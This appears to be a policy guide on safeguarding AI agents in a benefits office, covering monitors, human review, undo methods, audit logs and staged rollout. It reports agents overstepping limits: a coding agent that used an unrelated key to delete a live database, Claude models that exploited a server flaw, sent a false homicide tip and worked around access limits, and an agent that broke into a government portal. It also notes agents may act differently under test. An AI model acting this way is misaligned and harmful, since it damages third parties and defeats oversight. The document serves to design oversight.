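When the monitor acted as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns, the share of attack runs with an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent and from 48.3% to 5.8% for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks with the gate in place. These results come from small models in a simulated office, where the monitor had a complete record of events. When some of the record was missing, the gate blocked so many unknowns that only 76.7% of harmless tasks were finished.

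The written restrictions also helped the monitor catch violations that depended on earlier steps. It caught 86.2% of these violations with the restrictions and 37.5% without them. A benefits office could write a restriction that nothing from a medical report may go into a letter to a landlord. If the agent summarised a report and later used the summary in such a letter, the monitor would stop it. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to a person with a note of what is missing, which would suit a case file with an unreadable scan.

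### A test on simulated hospital records

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the work of a benefits office. Six agents updated invented radiology records from reports and letters. There were no attackers or dangerous commands, but some documents were misleading in ordinary ways, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side of the body.

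With permissions alone, agents put at least one serious error into the record in 19.4% of runs. Adding eleven fixed rules reduced this to 16.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance, and adding a model as a checker reduced it further to 13.2%. The checker removed only about a fifth of the serious errors that remained after the rules. The agents had usually opened the misleading document whether or not they made an error, so the errors came from how they interpreted it. Misreading the date a son moved out is the same kind of mistake, so an office should not expect its checker to catch 89% of those.

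Between 64% and 68% of the blocked actions were harmless, partly because most actions are proper. For example, if 1% of debts are wrong, a checker that blocks 80% of the wrong debts and 2% of the correct ones will be mistaken in about 70% of its blocks. The high proportion of proper actions also inflates reviewers' wrong refusals.

### Combining a checker with reviewers

The office can use a checker instead of a reviewer, have a reviewer decide only what the checker blocks, or require both to approve. The table compares these options for 10,000 debts, of which 100 are wrong. It assumes that reviewers miss 40% of errors, that the checker blocks 2% of correct debts, and that caseworkers fix any debt returned to them. It also assumes that a good checker misses 20% of errors, about what Codex and Qwen Code achieved with stated rules, and that a weak one misses 80%, in line with the radiology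 results.

| Arrangement | Human reviews | Wrong debts that get through: good checker | Wrong debts that get through: weak checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer only | 10,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Checker only, and blocked debts go back to a caseworker | None | 20 | 80 |
| Checker first, and a reviewer decides the blocked debts | 200–300 | 52 | 88 |
| Both must approve | 9,700–9,800 | 8–20 | 32–40 |

With a good checker, the office would do better using the checker alone than the reviewer alone. Letting a reviewer overturn the checker's blocks makes the result worse, because she releases some of the errors it caught. She would probably miss fewer than 40% of those errors, since nearly a third of the debts in her queue would be wrong instead of one in a hundred. With a weak checker, at least 80 wrong debts reach claimants if the debts it approves go out without review. The office cannot know whether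 its checker is good or weak until it tests it on its own letters.

Requiring approval from both the checker and a reviewer is the safest arrangement in either case, but it saves almost no reviewing time. The benefits office should still require both for award changes, debts and back payments, in line with the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners on high-stakes actions. This is especially important where the law requires a person to make the decision, because a checker's approval does not count as one.

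Address updates suit a checker better, provided they do not change the award. If 1% of updates are wrong and each error costs £50, a checker that caught only a fifth of the errors would save 10p per update. Running the checker costs very little, as one of the models that Beno tested cost $0.46 per thousand checks, but false blocks could cancel the saving. If the checker blocked 2% of correct updates and each block took £4 of a caseworker's time, the blocks would cost about 8p per update. At 3%, they would cost more than the checker saved.

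### When two checks multiply

The last row of the table gives ranges because, as with two human reviewers, the result depends on whether the checker and the reviewer miss the same debts. The share that both miss is

**(share the checker misses) × (share of those that the reviewer also misses)**

If the checker's and the reviewer's errors are unrelated, the reviewer misses her usual 40% of the wrong debts that the good checker lets through, and 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of wrong debts reach claimants. But a smudged date may be hard for both to read. If the reviewer misses every error that the checker missed, 20% of wrong debts reach claimants, the same as with the checker alone.

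Anthropic's figures show some overlap between the checker's errors and the testers'. The checker allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so both missed 110, or 10.4%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed about 9.5%. Adding a tester to the checker would have lowered the miss rate by less than one percentage point.

Two models' errors tend to overlap far more. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two automated agents that sorted cases were each wrong about a fifth of the time. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were unrelated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about two independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found greater overlap between accurate models and between models from the same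 developer. Having several agents approve each other's work, as the six agencies suggest for moderate stakes, may therefore give much less protection than the same number of independent checks.

Checks that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same errors. In Ghafouri's health-record test, fixed rules caught 71% of the planted errors and a majority vote of models caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, slightly more than the 96% expected if the two checks' misses were unrelated. For the benefits office, a rule that recalculates the debt from the dates on file would probably add more than a second model reading the same letter.

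The office can also hide the checker's answer until the reviewer has decided, as it would with the agent's date. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends directly measuring how much a model's errors overlap with its checker's. The office can do this for the checker and the reviewer by giving both the same planted errors and counting how many each one misses and how many both miss.

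## Undoing and recording what the agent did

Some wrong actions will get past any combination of checker and reviewer. The benefits office needs a way to correct them and a record of how they happened.

### Four methods of reversal

The office can keep old versions of a record, hold changes in a staging area, delay their release, or cancel them afterwards with new transactions.

**Restoring an old version** is the simplest way to undo an agent's change. The software saves the record before the agent changes it, and a caseworker can restore the saved copy later. However, other people keep working on the record in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on small text files in which somebody else made an edit after the agent's. Restoring the whole saved file recovered the original text but erased the later edit. Merging the two versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs,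 but not when they overlapped.

In a similar but more worrying test on a database, the agent created a table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change also erased that row, yet the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a before-and-after comparison would have found nothing wrong. The benefits office should restore only the fields the agent changed, and only if nobody has changed them since.

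**A staging area** holds the agent's changes before they take effect. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built software that applies an agent's changes to a shadow copy and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. When the task ends, the software checks the changes and messages together, then releases or discards them all. For the claimant whose son moved out, it would hold the new award, the debt and the letter, and one refusal would discard all three. This is the cleanest kind of reversal because nothing has happened yet, but it can't undo changes after release. An old benefits system may also have nowhere to hold an unfinished change.

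**A delay**, like the one suggested for address updates, helps only if a person or program is likely to notice the error before the action runs. If back payments go out at 17:00, a program that looks for duplicates can cancel one at 16:00, but people will rarely notice a misread date within an afternoon.

**A compensating action** is a new transaction that cancels the effect of an earlier one that nobody can erase. *POLAR* (2026) traces its use in agent research to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem on "sagas", long database jobs made up of smaller transactions. Bookkeepers do much the same when they correct a wrong entry by adding an opposite one and leaving both in the ledger. Similarly, after sending a mistaken debt notice, the office can cancel the debt and write to the recipient again.

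Whichever method the office uses, before the software acts it has to save what the reversal will need. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool has one part that saves this information, a second that acts and a third that restores the earlier state. Tools that make payments or send outside mail have no third part, and the software marks them as unrecoverable. *CoAgent* also deletes the saved information when the agent's session ends. That may suit a short technical job, but the office should keep the information much longer because a claimant may take weeks to notice a wrong award.

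Some reversals also have a deadline. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that every call return the deadline for undoing it, and that a chain of calls take the earliest of these deadlines. If the office can withdraw a letter until 16:00 and a payment until 17:00, it has until 16:00 to undo both.

The caseworker's screen needs to show these limits clearly. The design in *Task-State Governance* (2026) shows which steps a reversal would restore and marks the effects it cannot cancel. Without such a warning, a caseworker who clicks "undo" on an award change might assume that this also stopped the letter.

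### A live database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in its login details. It found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete, in nine seconds, a storage volume that turned out to hold the live data. Crane had created the key to manage web domains and did not know it could delete anything.

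The hosting company, Railway, kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to be gone too. The latest copy Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, customers came to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). By then PocketOS was running on the three-month-old copy, so someone presumably had to merge the recovered records with whatever the firms had entered since.

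Railway already had a safeguard against this, but only in its dashboard. Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the dashboard delayed every deletion by 48 hours, while the API, which programs use, deleted data immediately. The company had known about the difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee told the customer that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. It is unclear whether an agent was involved. Railway (2026) has since extended the delay to the API.

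The benefits office should test its undo procedure through the route the agent uses, because that route may lack the safeguards on the caseworkers' screens. It should also keep backups that the agent cannot reach with any key available to it, preferably with a different supplier. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted an Australian investment fund's data, though no AI agent was involved. Copies in a second region did not save the data, but a backup with another company did, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024).

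### Reversing a chain of changes

A backup would help a claimant much less if the office has wrongly cut her award, because the error soon spreads beyond the database. Suppose a claimant writes on 1 July that her son went away on 3 June for a ten-week job and will be back in August. Under the office's rules, an absence this short does not affect her award. But David Orr, the caseworker, files the letter under "household member has left", the agent bases its proposals on that, and the reviewer misses the mistake.

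| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The award falls from £210 to £170 a week, starting from 3 June. The office raises a debt of £160 for the four weeks already paid. |
| 3 July | The software posts a debt notice to the claimant. It also tells her landlord that her household has changed, because part of the award is rent support. |
| 8, 15 and 22 July | She receives £150 each week, which is the lower award minus £20 towards the debt. |
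| 24 July | She rings the office, and a caseworker finds the mistake. |

By now she is £180 short, of which £120 comes from the lower award and £60 from the deductions.

Compensating actions normally run in reverse order, starting with the last change. *POLAR* describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares these actions when it plans the work and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. The benefits office has reason to do the same. If the caseworker corrects the award first, the software will calculate that the claimant is owed £120, but it will also show £100 of the debt still outstanding. Many offices set their software to pay off debts from arrears, in which case she would receive only £20. If the caseworker cancels the debt but leaves the deduction running, the next payment may be £20 short.

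The full repair has nine steps:

1. **Stop further harm.** The caseworker suspends the deduction before the next payment on 29 July and blocks the agent from the case.
2. **Cancel the deduction.** She removes the instruction to take £20 a week.
3. **Cancel the debt.** She cancels the whole £160, not just the £100 outstanding, so that the £60 already collected becomes money owed to the claimant.
4. **Correct the award.** She restores £210 a week from 3 June and puts the son back in the household. She leaves everything else alone, because on 20 July a colleague added a £15 supplement that starts in August, and restoring the whole record from 1 July would delete it.
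5. **Pay what is owed.** The office pays £180 the same day, after checking that the software has not already sent part of it.
6. **Correct what other people were told.** The office tells the landlord that the household has not changed, and does the same for any other department that received the data.
7. **Make good the knock-on losses.** If the landlord charged £25 for late rent, the office asks for the charge to be withdrawn, or pays it.
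8. **Write to the claimant.** The letter explains the mistake, gives the new figures and says how to challenge them.
9. **Look for other cases.** Someone searches for other temporary absences that the office treated as departures.

The letters are an exception to the reverse order. The software sent them before it took the first deduction, but the corrections have to wait until the figures are final.

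The corrections are consequential actions too, so they also need human authorisation. Otherwise a fraudster could get a genuine debt cancelled by claiming it was a mistake. A caseworker should prepare the first four corrections and the payment as one plan, and a reviewer who did not authorise the original change should decide whether to approve it. The office can suspend the deduction without waiting for the reviewer, because the deduction is easy to restart.

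### What the office cannot restore

Paying the £180 does not undo the three weeks in which the claimant had £60 a week less to live on. If she missed her rent, the landlord may have started eviction proceedings or recorded arrears that a future landlord will ask about. The office can pay the £25 charge and write to the landlord, but it may not be able to get the record removed.

The landlord also knows something about her family that he had no reason to know. He will learn from a correction that the first letter was wrong, and may learn even more if it explains why. The office should say only that her household has not changed, without mentioning the son's job.

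Deleting the agent's conversation does not undo its actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's context, which its operator can always cut back to an earlier point, and the outside world, which the operator can restore only in part. Restarting the agent from a point before its mistake would remove the mistake from its input, but the affected claimant would still be short of money.

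The Government of Canada suggests measuring how long it takes to pause an agent, how long it takes to fix an error and how many cases are affected. In this example the fix took a day, but nobody noticed the error for 22 days, so the office would gain most from finding such errors sooner.

### How far researchers have tested undo

Several research groups now treat an agent's whole task as a transaction. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines this as a task that takes effect only if it meets all its conditions, and otherwise the software rolls back or compensates for whatever the agent has done.

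Some of the most detailed results come from Chen and colleagues, who ran 45 multi-step tasks in which an agent would break a policy, for example by including a secret from a log file in a message to colleagues. Without protection, all 45 violations took effect. Methods adapted from existing defences stopped 14 in time, and the staging software stopped all 45. In five separate tests of reversal, the software typically restored the earlier state in about four thousandths of a second.

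These figures come from tasks the researchers designed to show the problem, in areas such as coding, office work and customer support. The fast reversals restored local files, not records that other departments had already used. Waghmare and Sufi likewise used invented files and small test databases. Neither group tested its method on a live benefits, payroll or payment system, where one change may trigger a letter, an overnight recalculation and a bank transfer in three different programs.

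Few agent systems can do even the simpler kind of undoing. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that undoing effects on the outside world was rarer still. The survey attributes this to poor records. If an agent does not record which information led to which action, nobody can later find all the actions that were based on a false piece of information.

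For now, an office should assume that its staff will do most of the repair by hand. It could rehearse this in a copy of its systems by making the wrong award change described above, letting the overnight jobs run, and having a caseworker correct the award and its effects from the written steps.

### What to record

An audit log is a record of actions and authorisations that the agent cannot alter. For the wrong award change, a useful entry would look like this:

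| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Letter 88213, received 1 July. David Orr filed it under "household member has left". |
| Data read | The letter, and the household, award and payment sections of case 6035, version 12 |
| Tool call | Change the weekly amount from £210 to £170, starting from 3 June |
| Result | Held at the gate on 1 July, carried out on 2 July at 11:31, case now at version 13 |
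| Rule applied | Permission policy for departures, version 4, and the benefit rule on household size |
| Authorisation | The reviewer's name, the time, and the documents on her screen |
| Model | The model's exact version, and version 9 of the office's instructions |
| Effects | Debt 7719, the deduction, and the letters to the claimant and the landlord |

The first row shows that the mistake began when Orr chose the wrong type of change. The agent and the reviewer each then had a chance to catch it. Without that row, the office would probably blame the model for misreading the letter and might replace it. Recording the model's version helps when the model may be at fault. If errors double in the week after the supplier installs a new version, the office can find every action that version took.

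The agent's explanation is a poor substitute for these entries. Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion at PocketOS and published its reply as a written confession. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. This may be accurate, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. The office can keep such explanations, labelled as the agent's, but an investigator should rely on the tool calls.

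Running the agent again is no substitute either, because it may act differently the second time.

### Protecting the log and the people in it

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. In the benefits office, the policy engine, the approval queue and the releasing program would write the entries, and the agent would have no tool to write them. The log should be on a separate machine with its own logins, run by people outside the changes team. Each entry can include a hash of the one before it, so altering or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash, so the office should send the latest hash to an outside auditor each day.

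The six agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare the agents' reports with the system logs. If an agent reports that it drafted a letter but the case system shows a changed award, somebody should investigate.

A complete log would also duplicate everyone's case file. The Government of Canada advises departments to record the tool's name, the time, the outcome and the type of data passed to the tool, and to record the actual values only when needed for oversight, security or programme integrity. For an address update, the log can record that the address changed between versions 12 and 13, because the case system already holds both addresses. For a payment, the log needs to include the amount and some way to identify the account so that an auditor can compare the entry with the bank's records.

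Letters should stay in the document store, with only their reference number and hash in the log. The hash shows whether anyone has altered the letter since it was logged. Hashing is less useful for hiding a short item such as a date of birth, because a century has only about 36,500 dates and anyone could hash them all to find the match.

The office should also record who reads the log, and delete entries once nobody can appeal the decision, recover the debt or investigate the payment. Deleting them after 90 days to save space would be a mistake if claimants have longer than that to appeal.

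### A wrong payment that no single log explains

In the six agencies' scenario, several agents together approve a wrong payment, and investigators cannot tell which one caused it. The benefits office could easily face the same problem because it has split its payment work between programs for security.

Suppose a claimant lost his job seven weeks ago and is owed an extra £60 a week, or £420 in total. The agent that reads the letter enters "eight weeks" on the form. The preparing agent's log shows a correct calculation, 8 × £60 = £480. The queue's log shows that a reviewer authorised £480, and the releasing program's log shows that it paid £480 into the right account. Every log is accurate, and the mistake appears only when somebody compares the form with the letter.

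The remedy is to give each task a single number when the letter arrives and have every program include it in its entries. An investigator can then find the whole sequence with one search. The entries must also identify the letter, because otherwise the sequence would start with the form and look consistent.

### The ten-payment test

An auditor can test all this in a day or two. She picks ten payments at random and gives them to someone who did not work on the cases and may not ask those who did. For each payment, that person has to find:

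- the letter or event that started it, and who assigned the task
- what each agent read and did
- the rule and the figures behind the amount
- who authorised it, and what that person could see
- the model version, and the notice that the claimant received

The auditor should choose which payments to check from the bank's records rather than the log, because a payment that went out by some forgotten route will be missing from the log.

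She should also time each reconstruction, because that time determines how quickly the office can help people after a large error. If 300 claimants may have lost money and each case takes 20 minutes, three people could finish the 100 hours of work in a week. If each case takes three hours, the same three people would need eight weeks to finish 900 hours of work.

As with batches, a small sample can miss a rare problem. If one payment in twenty is untraceable, a sample of ten has only a 40% chance of including one. An office that passes should repeat the test every few months with new payments, and include some award changes that led to a debt.

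In a second exercise, the auditor names a cause, such as one version of the reading agent's instructions, and asks for every payment it affected. The office would need to run this search for the last step of the repair, and may be unable to do so even if it can use the log to explain a single payment.

### Errors that nobody looked for

Even a good log helps only if someone reads it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that its Claude models took on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when they should not have, and worked around limits on what they could access. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact and notified the agencies involved.

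In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, among other things, but "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Lists of forbidden actions usually have such gaps, which is why the benefits office's policy ends with a row that refuses everything else.

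Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and that it never reached an investigator. This was fortunate, because Anthropic could not have recalled the tip once detectives were following it up. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives 7 October as the date Anthropic told the police, which was 81 days after the model submitted the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". After Anthropic told them, they found the entry in their own records.

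OpenAI took 54 days to discover that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, during an internal test. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, objects that officials then had to work out what the company's software had done. A claimant who has to prove that an office's agent made a mistake faces a similar task with far fewer resources.

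A search for an agent's past actions can miss incidents if it leaves out some of the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of them. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and these contained the fourth case, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. To avoid a similar gap, the benefits office should keep a list of every system its agents can reach and check that each one sends its records to the log.

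The office should also use software to report the first time the agent takes any new kind of action, such as submitting a form to an outside website, and have a person look at these reports every day.

### Notice and appeal

The claimant in the worked example found the error herself, and she might have found it three weeks earlier if the notice had been clearer. A letter that says only "your award has changed to £170" gives her nothing to check. She would have spotted the mistake at once if the office had written instead: "We understood from your letter of 1 July that your son moved out on 3 June. If that is wrong, please tell us."

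The agent can draft this sentence, but the fact and the date should come from the log entry for the change, so that the notice shows what the office relied on. The notice should also state that software prepared the decision and an official authorised it, explain how to challenge it and by when, and give the task number. When she rings, whoever answers can use that number to open the whole sequence of log entries instead of asking her to explain the case from the start.

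If she appeals, the office should give her and the appeal body the letter and the relevant log entries in plain language. It may need to remove details about other people and its own security, but not the reviewer's role, the rule or the figures. An office that cannot produce these records will struggle to show that an official really made the decision.

The office should also suspend deductions as soon as she disputes the debt. If the debt is correct, the office gets its £160 a few weeks late, but if it is wrong, she avoids losing another £20 every week while she waits. The corrected decision needs its own notice and, where the law allows, a new appeal period, because she may disagree with the new figures too.

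When the search for similar cases finds other people who received wrong decisions, the office should correct their awards, pay them and explain what happened, without waiting for them to appeal.

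## Widening the agent's authority in stages

The benefits office could grant its agent a little authority at first and add more as results come in, instead of connecting it to every case at the start. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this gradual approach, using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's access and when to cut it back.

### Why start small

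Suppose the agent misreads the date in one letter out of twenty, and the office takes six weeks to notice. If the agent handles 10,000 letters a month, about 750 claimants get a wrong decision, compared with about 38 if it handles 500.

This assumes that the office notices just as quickly with fewer letters, which is doubtful. If it investigates only after the tenth complaint, that complaint will take twenty times as long to arrive, and about as many people will suffer. Starting small protects claimants only if the office uses the low volume to check each case more closely. With 500 letters a month, or about 24 a working day, caseworkers can redo every one, and they would probably find the misread date in the first day or two.

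Limits are also easier to tighten early on, because the caseworkers who used to do the work are still there and the office can take an action away from the agent without creating a backlog. Staff need time to learn the agent's faults. After a month they may know that it handles letters about new jobs well but often treats a temporary absence as a departure.

### Three systems that went to full scale

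The best-known failures of automated benefits systems came before AI agents, and they support gradual deployment less simply than people often assume.

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income from tax records, spread evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while out of work. Anyone who could not disprove the difference received a demand for repayment.

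Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). By Christmas 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

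Robodebt began with a pilot in 2015, and the department paused it in January 2017 after public criticism. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) helps to explain why neither step was enough. Government lawyers had doubted the legality of income averaging in 2014, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention it. The pause dealt with problems in the rollout but did not address the method. A senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation, which concluded in April 2017 that the scheme followed the law. The scheme continued until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful.

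The Robodebt method would have been unlawful however many pilot cases went smoothly. The benefits office should therefore settle the legal question before the first stage. Someone outside the project should see the legal advice and the raw results, and decide whether the agent passes each test. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended genuinely consulting frontline staff, giving them better ways to report problems, and publishing the rules so that independent experts can examine them.

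In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS, which decided many fraud cases with no human involvement until 2015. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread income evenly over weeks in which people had not earned it. Penalties could reach four times the amount in dispute. The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings made by the computer alone and found that 85% were wrong. It also reviewed 22,589 findings with some human involvement and found that 44% were wrong.

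Michigan's experience is the clearest argument for starting small. If officials there had checked the first 20 computer findings by hand, they could have expected about 17 to be wrong.

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority chose which claims to check using a risk model that factored in whether the claimant was a Dutch national. Officials then decided the cases. Under a harsh reading of the law, parents who could not document a small part of their costs had to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

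Deploying the model more slowly would have helped these families only a little, because officials and the strict rule caused most of the harm. The authority also had an early warning in 2017, when the National Ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped, but most victims waited years for compensation. Finding an error while it affects few people is of little use unless somebody has to act on it, so the benefits office should write down in advance what will make it return the agent to an earlier stage.

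### Five stages for the benefits office

Each type of action goes through the stages separately. Address updates may reach the last stage while actions on debts permanently require human authorisation. Changes of bank account never enter even the first stage.

**Running alongside staff.** The agent receives a copy of each letter and prepares its proposals, but no system carries them out. A caseworker handles the case as usual, without seeing the proposals. If the two differ, another person works out the right answer, because the caseworker may be wrong. That person also checks some cases where they agree. These checks give the office an error rate for its own staff, which it may never have measured.

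**Drafting only.** Caseworkers now see the agent's drafts before acting, and the office counts their corrections. The Government of Canada recommends displaying the agent's permission level, such as "draft only", with a short list of what it can and cannot do.

**Acting behind a gate.** This is the arrangement the office planned for award changes, back payments and debts.

**Acting with sampled review.** The agent's actions take effect at once, and reviewers check a random sample by the next working day. An error may affect a claimant before a reviewer catches it, so this stage is only for actions that the office can easily reverse and that the law does not require a person to take.

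**Acting alone within limits.** Reviewers no longer routinely check the agent's actions, but the policy engine still caps their number and size. Someone also redoes a small random sample of the agent's work every month, because otherwise the office could not tell when to return it to an earlier stage.

The thresholds below are examples, and each office should set its own. A serious error is one that would wrongly change someone's money, rights or access to a service.

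| Stage | Entry test | Exit test | Step back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alongside staff | Lawyers have approved the method, and the agent can only read. | 300 checked proposals contain no serious error. | The agent tries to open files outside its task. Switch it off until someone finds the cause. |
| Drafting only | Caseworkers know the agent's faults from the first stage and can see the original letter. | Over three months, caseworkers correct fewer than 2% of drafts in substance and catch at least 60% of planted errors. | Corrections double in a month, or the catch rate falls below 50%. |
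| Behind a gate | A skilled tester has failed to get round the gate, and staff have rehearsed a repair. | Someone independent redoes 3,000 proposals and finds no serious error. | Any action bypasses the gate, or a monthly sample of 300 proposals contains two serious errors. |
| Sampled review | The law allows it, and caseworkers can reverse the action within a day. | Twelve monthly samples of 300 pass, including the months when benefit rates change. | A monthly sample contains two serious errors. |
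| Alone within limits | The policy engine enforces limits per case, per day and in total. | None. The monthly sample continues. | A sample contains two serious errors, or nobody can explain an action. |

A reasonable check is to review a sample of 300 of the agent's actions each month and raise an alarm if two or more are wrong. If the agent gets 0.1% of actions wrong, the alarm will go off by chance in about 4% of months. If the error rate has risen to 1%, the alarm will go off in the first month about 80% of the time.

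The system should move an agent back to an earlier stage automatically when problems appear. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly, and controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. In the benefits office, software can lower the agent's stage without human approval, but only a person can raise it.

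Frontline staff should also be able to trigger a review, so that managers hear about errors from caseworkers long before legislators do. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a member of Congress said some employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had reported incorrect information from its claims-processing tools.

### What 300 clean cases prove

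The 300 and the 3,000 in the table come from a simple calculation. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance that n unrelated cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible is the one at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

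After 300 cases without an error, the 95% upper bound on the agent's error rate is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but there are too few cases to establish that. At 10,000 actions a month, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10 errors a month, or 120 a year.

The 1% bound assumes that somebody checked the cases properly. If the checkers catch only 60% of errors, 300 apparently clean cases count as about 180, and the bound rises to 1.7%. The office would need 500 such cases to bring it back to 1%. This is why a third person redoes the work in the first stage instead of glancing over it.

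The bound also applies only to the whole group. If one claimant in nine writes in a second language, 300 letters include about 33 from these claimants. Even if none of those 33 letters has an error, the error rate for this group could still be as high as 9%. The office should collect extra letters from any group it has reason to worry about.

Repeating the test can let an agent pass by chance. Suppose the agent gets 1% of cases wrong, and the office tests it on a new set of 300 each month until it passes. It has only a 5% chance of passing in any one month, but a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year. The office should therefore allow a new attempt only after someone has found and fixed the cause of the failure.

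A rule that allows no errors also fails good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the target, has a 22% chance of handling 3,000 cases without an error. The office can allow for this by accepting a few errors in a larger sample. With one error the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two about 6.3/n, so an agent with two errors in 6,300 cases meets the same 0.1% standard.

Checking 3,000 cases by redoing them, at 20 minutes each, takes 1,000 hours and costs £30,000 in wages. The expense may be justified for address updates if the office makes 100,000 of them a year, but probably not for a type of change it makes 200 times a year.

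### When the bound no longer applies

The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Changing the model breaks this assumption immediately. The old model handled the 3,000 clean cases, and although they give some reason for optimism about its successor, the count has to start again.

The agent's error rate can rise without any change to the agent, because the letters can change. Suppose the agent has met its 0.1% error bound, and then a new rule on rent support prompts a fifth of all letters. If the agent gets 5% of those wrong, its overall error rate is at least 1%, ten times the bound.

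Claimants' own use of AI may change the letters more gradually. Schmitz and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini are for help with government. They expect surges of AI-written submissions to be most likely in services that are complex and financially attractive, as benefits are. An agent that passed its tests on short handwritten notes may do worse on six polished pages that give the date three times.

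Attackers are an even bigger problem, because they do not send typical letters. A fraudster can try different wordings until one works and then use it a hundred times. If none of the 3,000 test letters contained an attack, the clean record is no evidence of how the agent handles them. The office has to rely on permissions and limits to protect against attacks, and on testers who write hostile letters on purpose.

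The agent may also behave differently during a test, a risk that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about. The office can reduce this problem by using real letters and the normal tools in the first stage, but an agent might still detect that its proposals never take effect. This is another reason never to stop the monthly samples of live work.

### Drift in the agent and in the staff

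An agent's work can get worse without any single incident. A form may get a new layout, a tool may start returning dates in another format, or the office may not update its instructions when the rules change in April. The Government of Canada calls for occasional spot checks, and for human experts to do some of the agent's tasks by hand and compare the results. The comparison may show that the people, rather than the agent, need retraining.

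Small samples can detect only large increases in the agent's error rate. If caseworkers redo 50 cases a month and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. A year of samples without errors would lower that limit to about 0.5%, but only if nothing changed during the year.

The Canadian guide warns that people who hand over their decisions become less practised at the work and slower to notice when something is wrong. In the benefits office, a new caseworker might go a whole year without calculating an award. Each caseworker could do one case in twenty from scratch, with the agent's proposal hidden until the end. This would keep caseworkers in practice and give the office its comparison figures.

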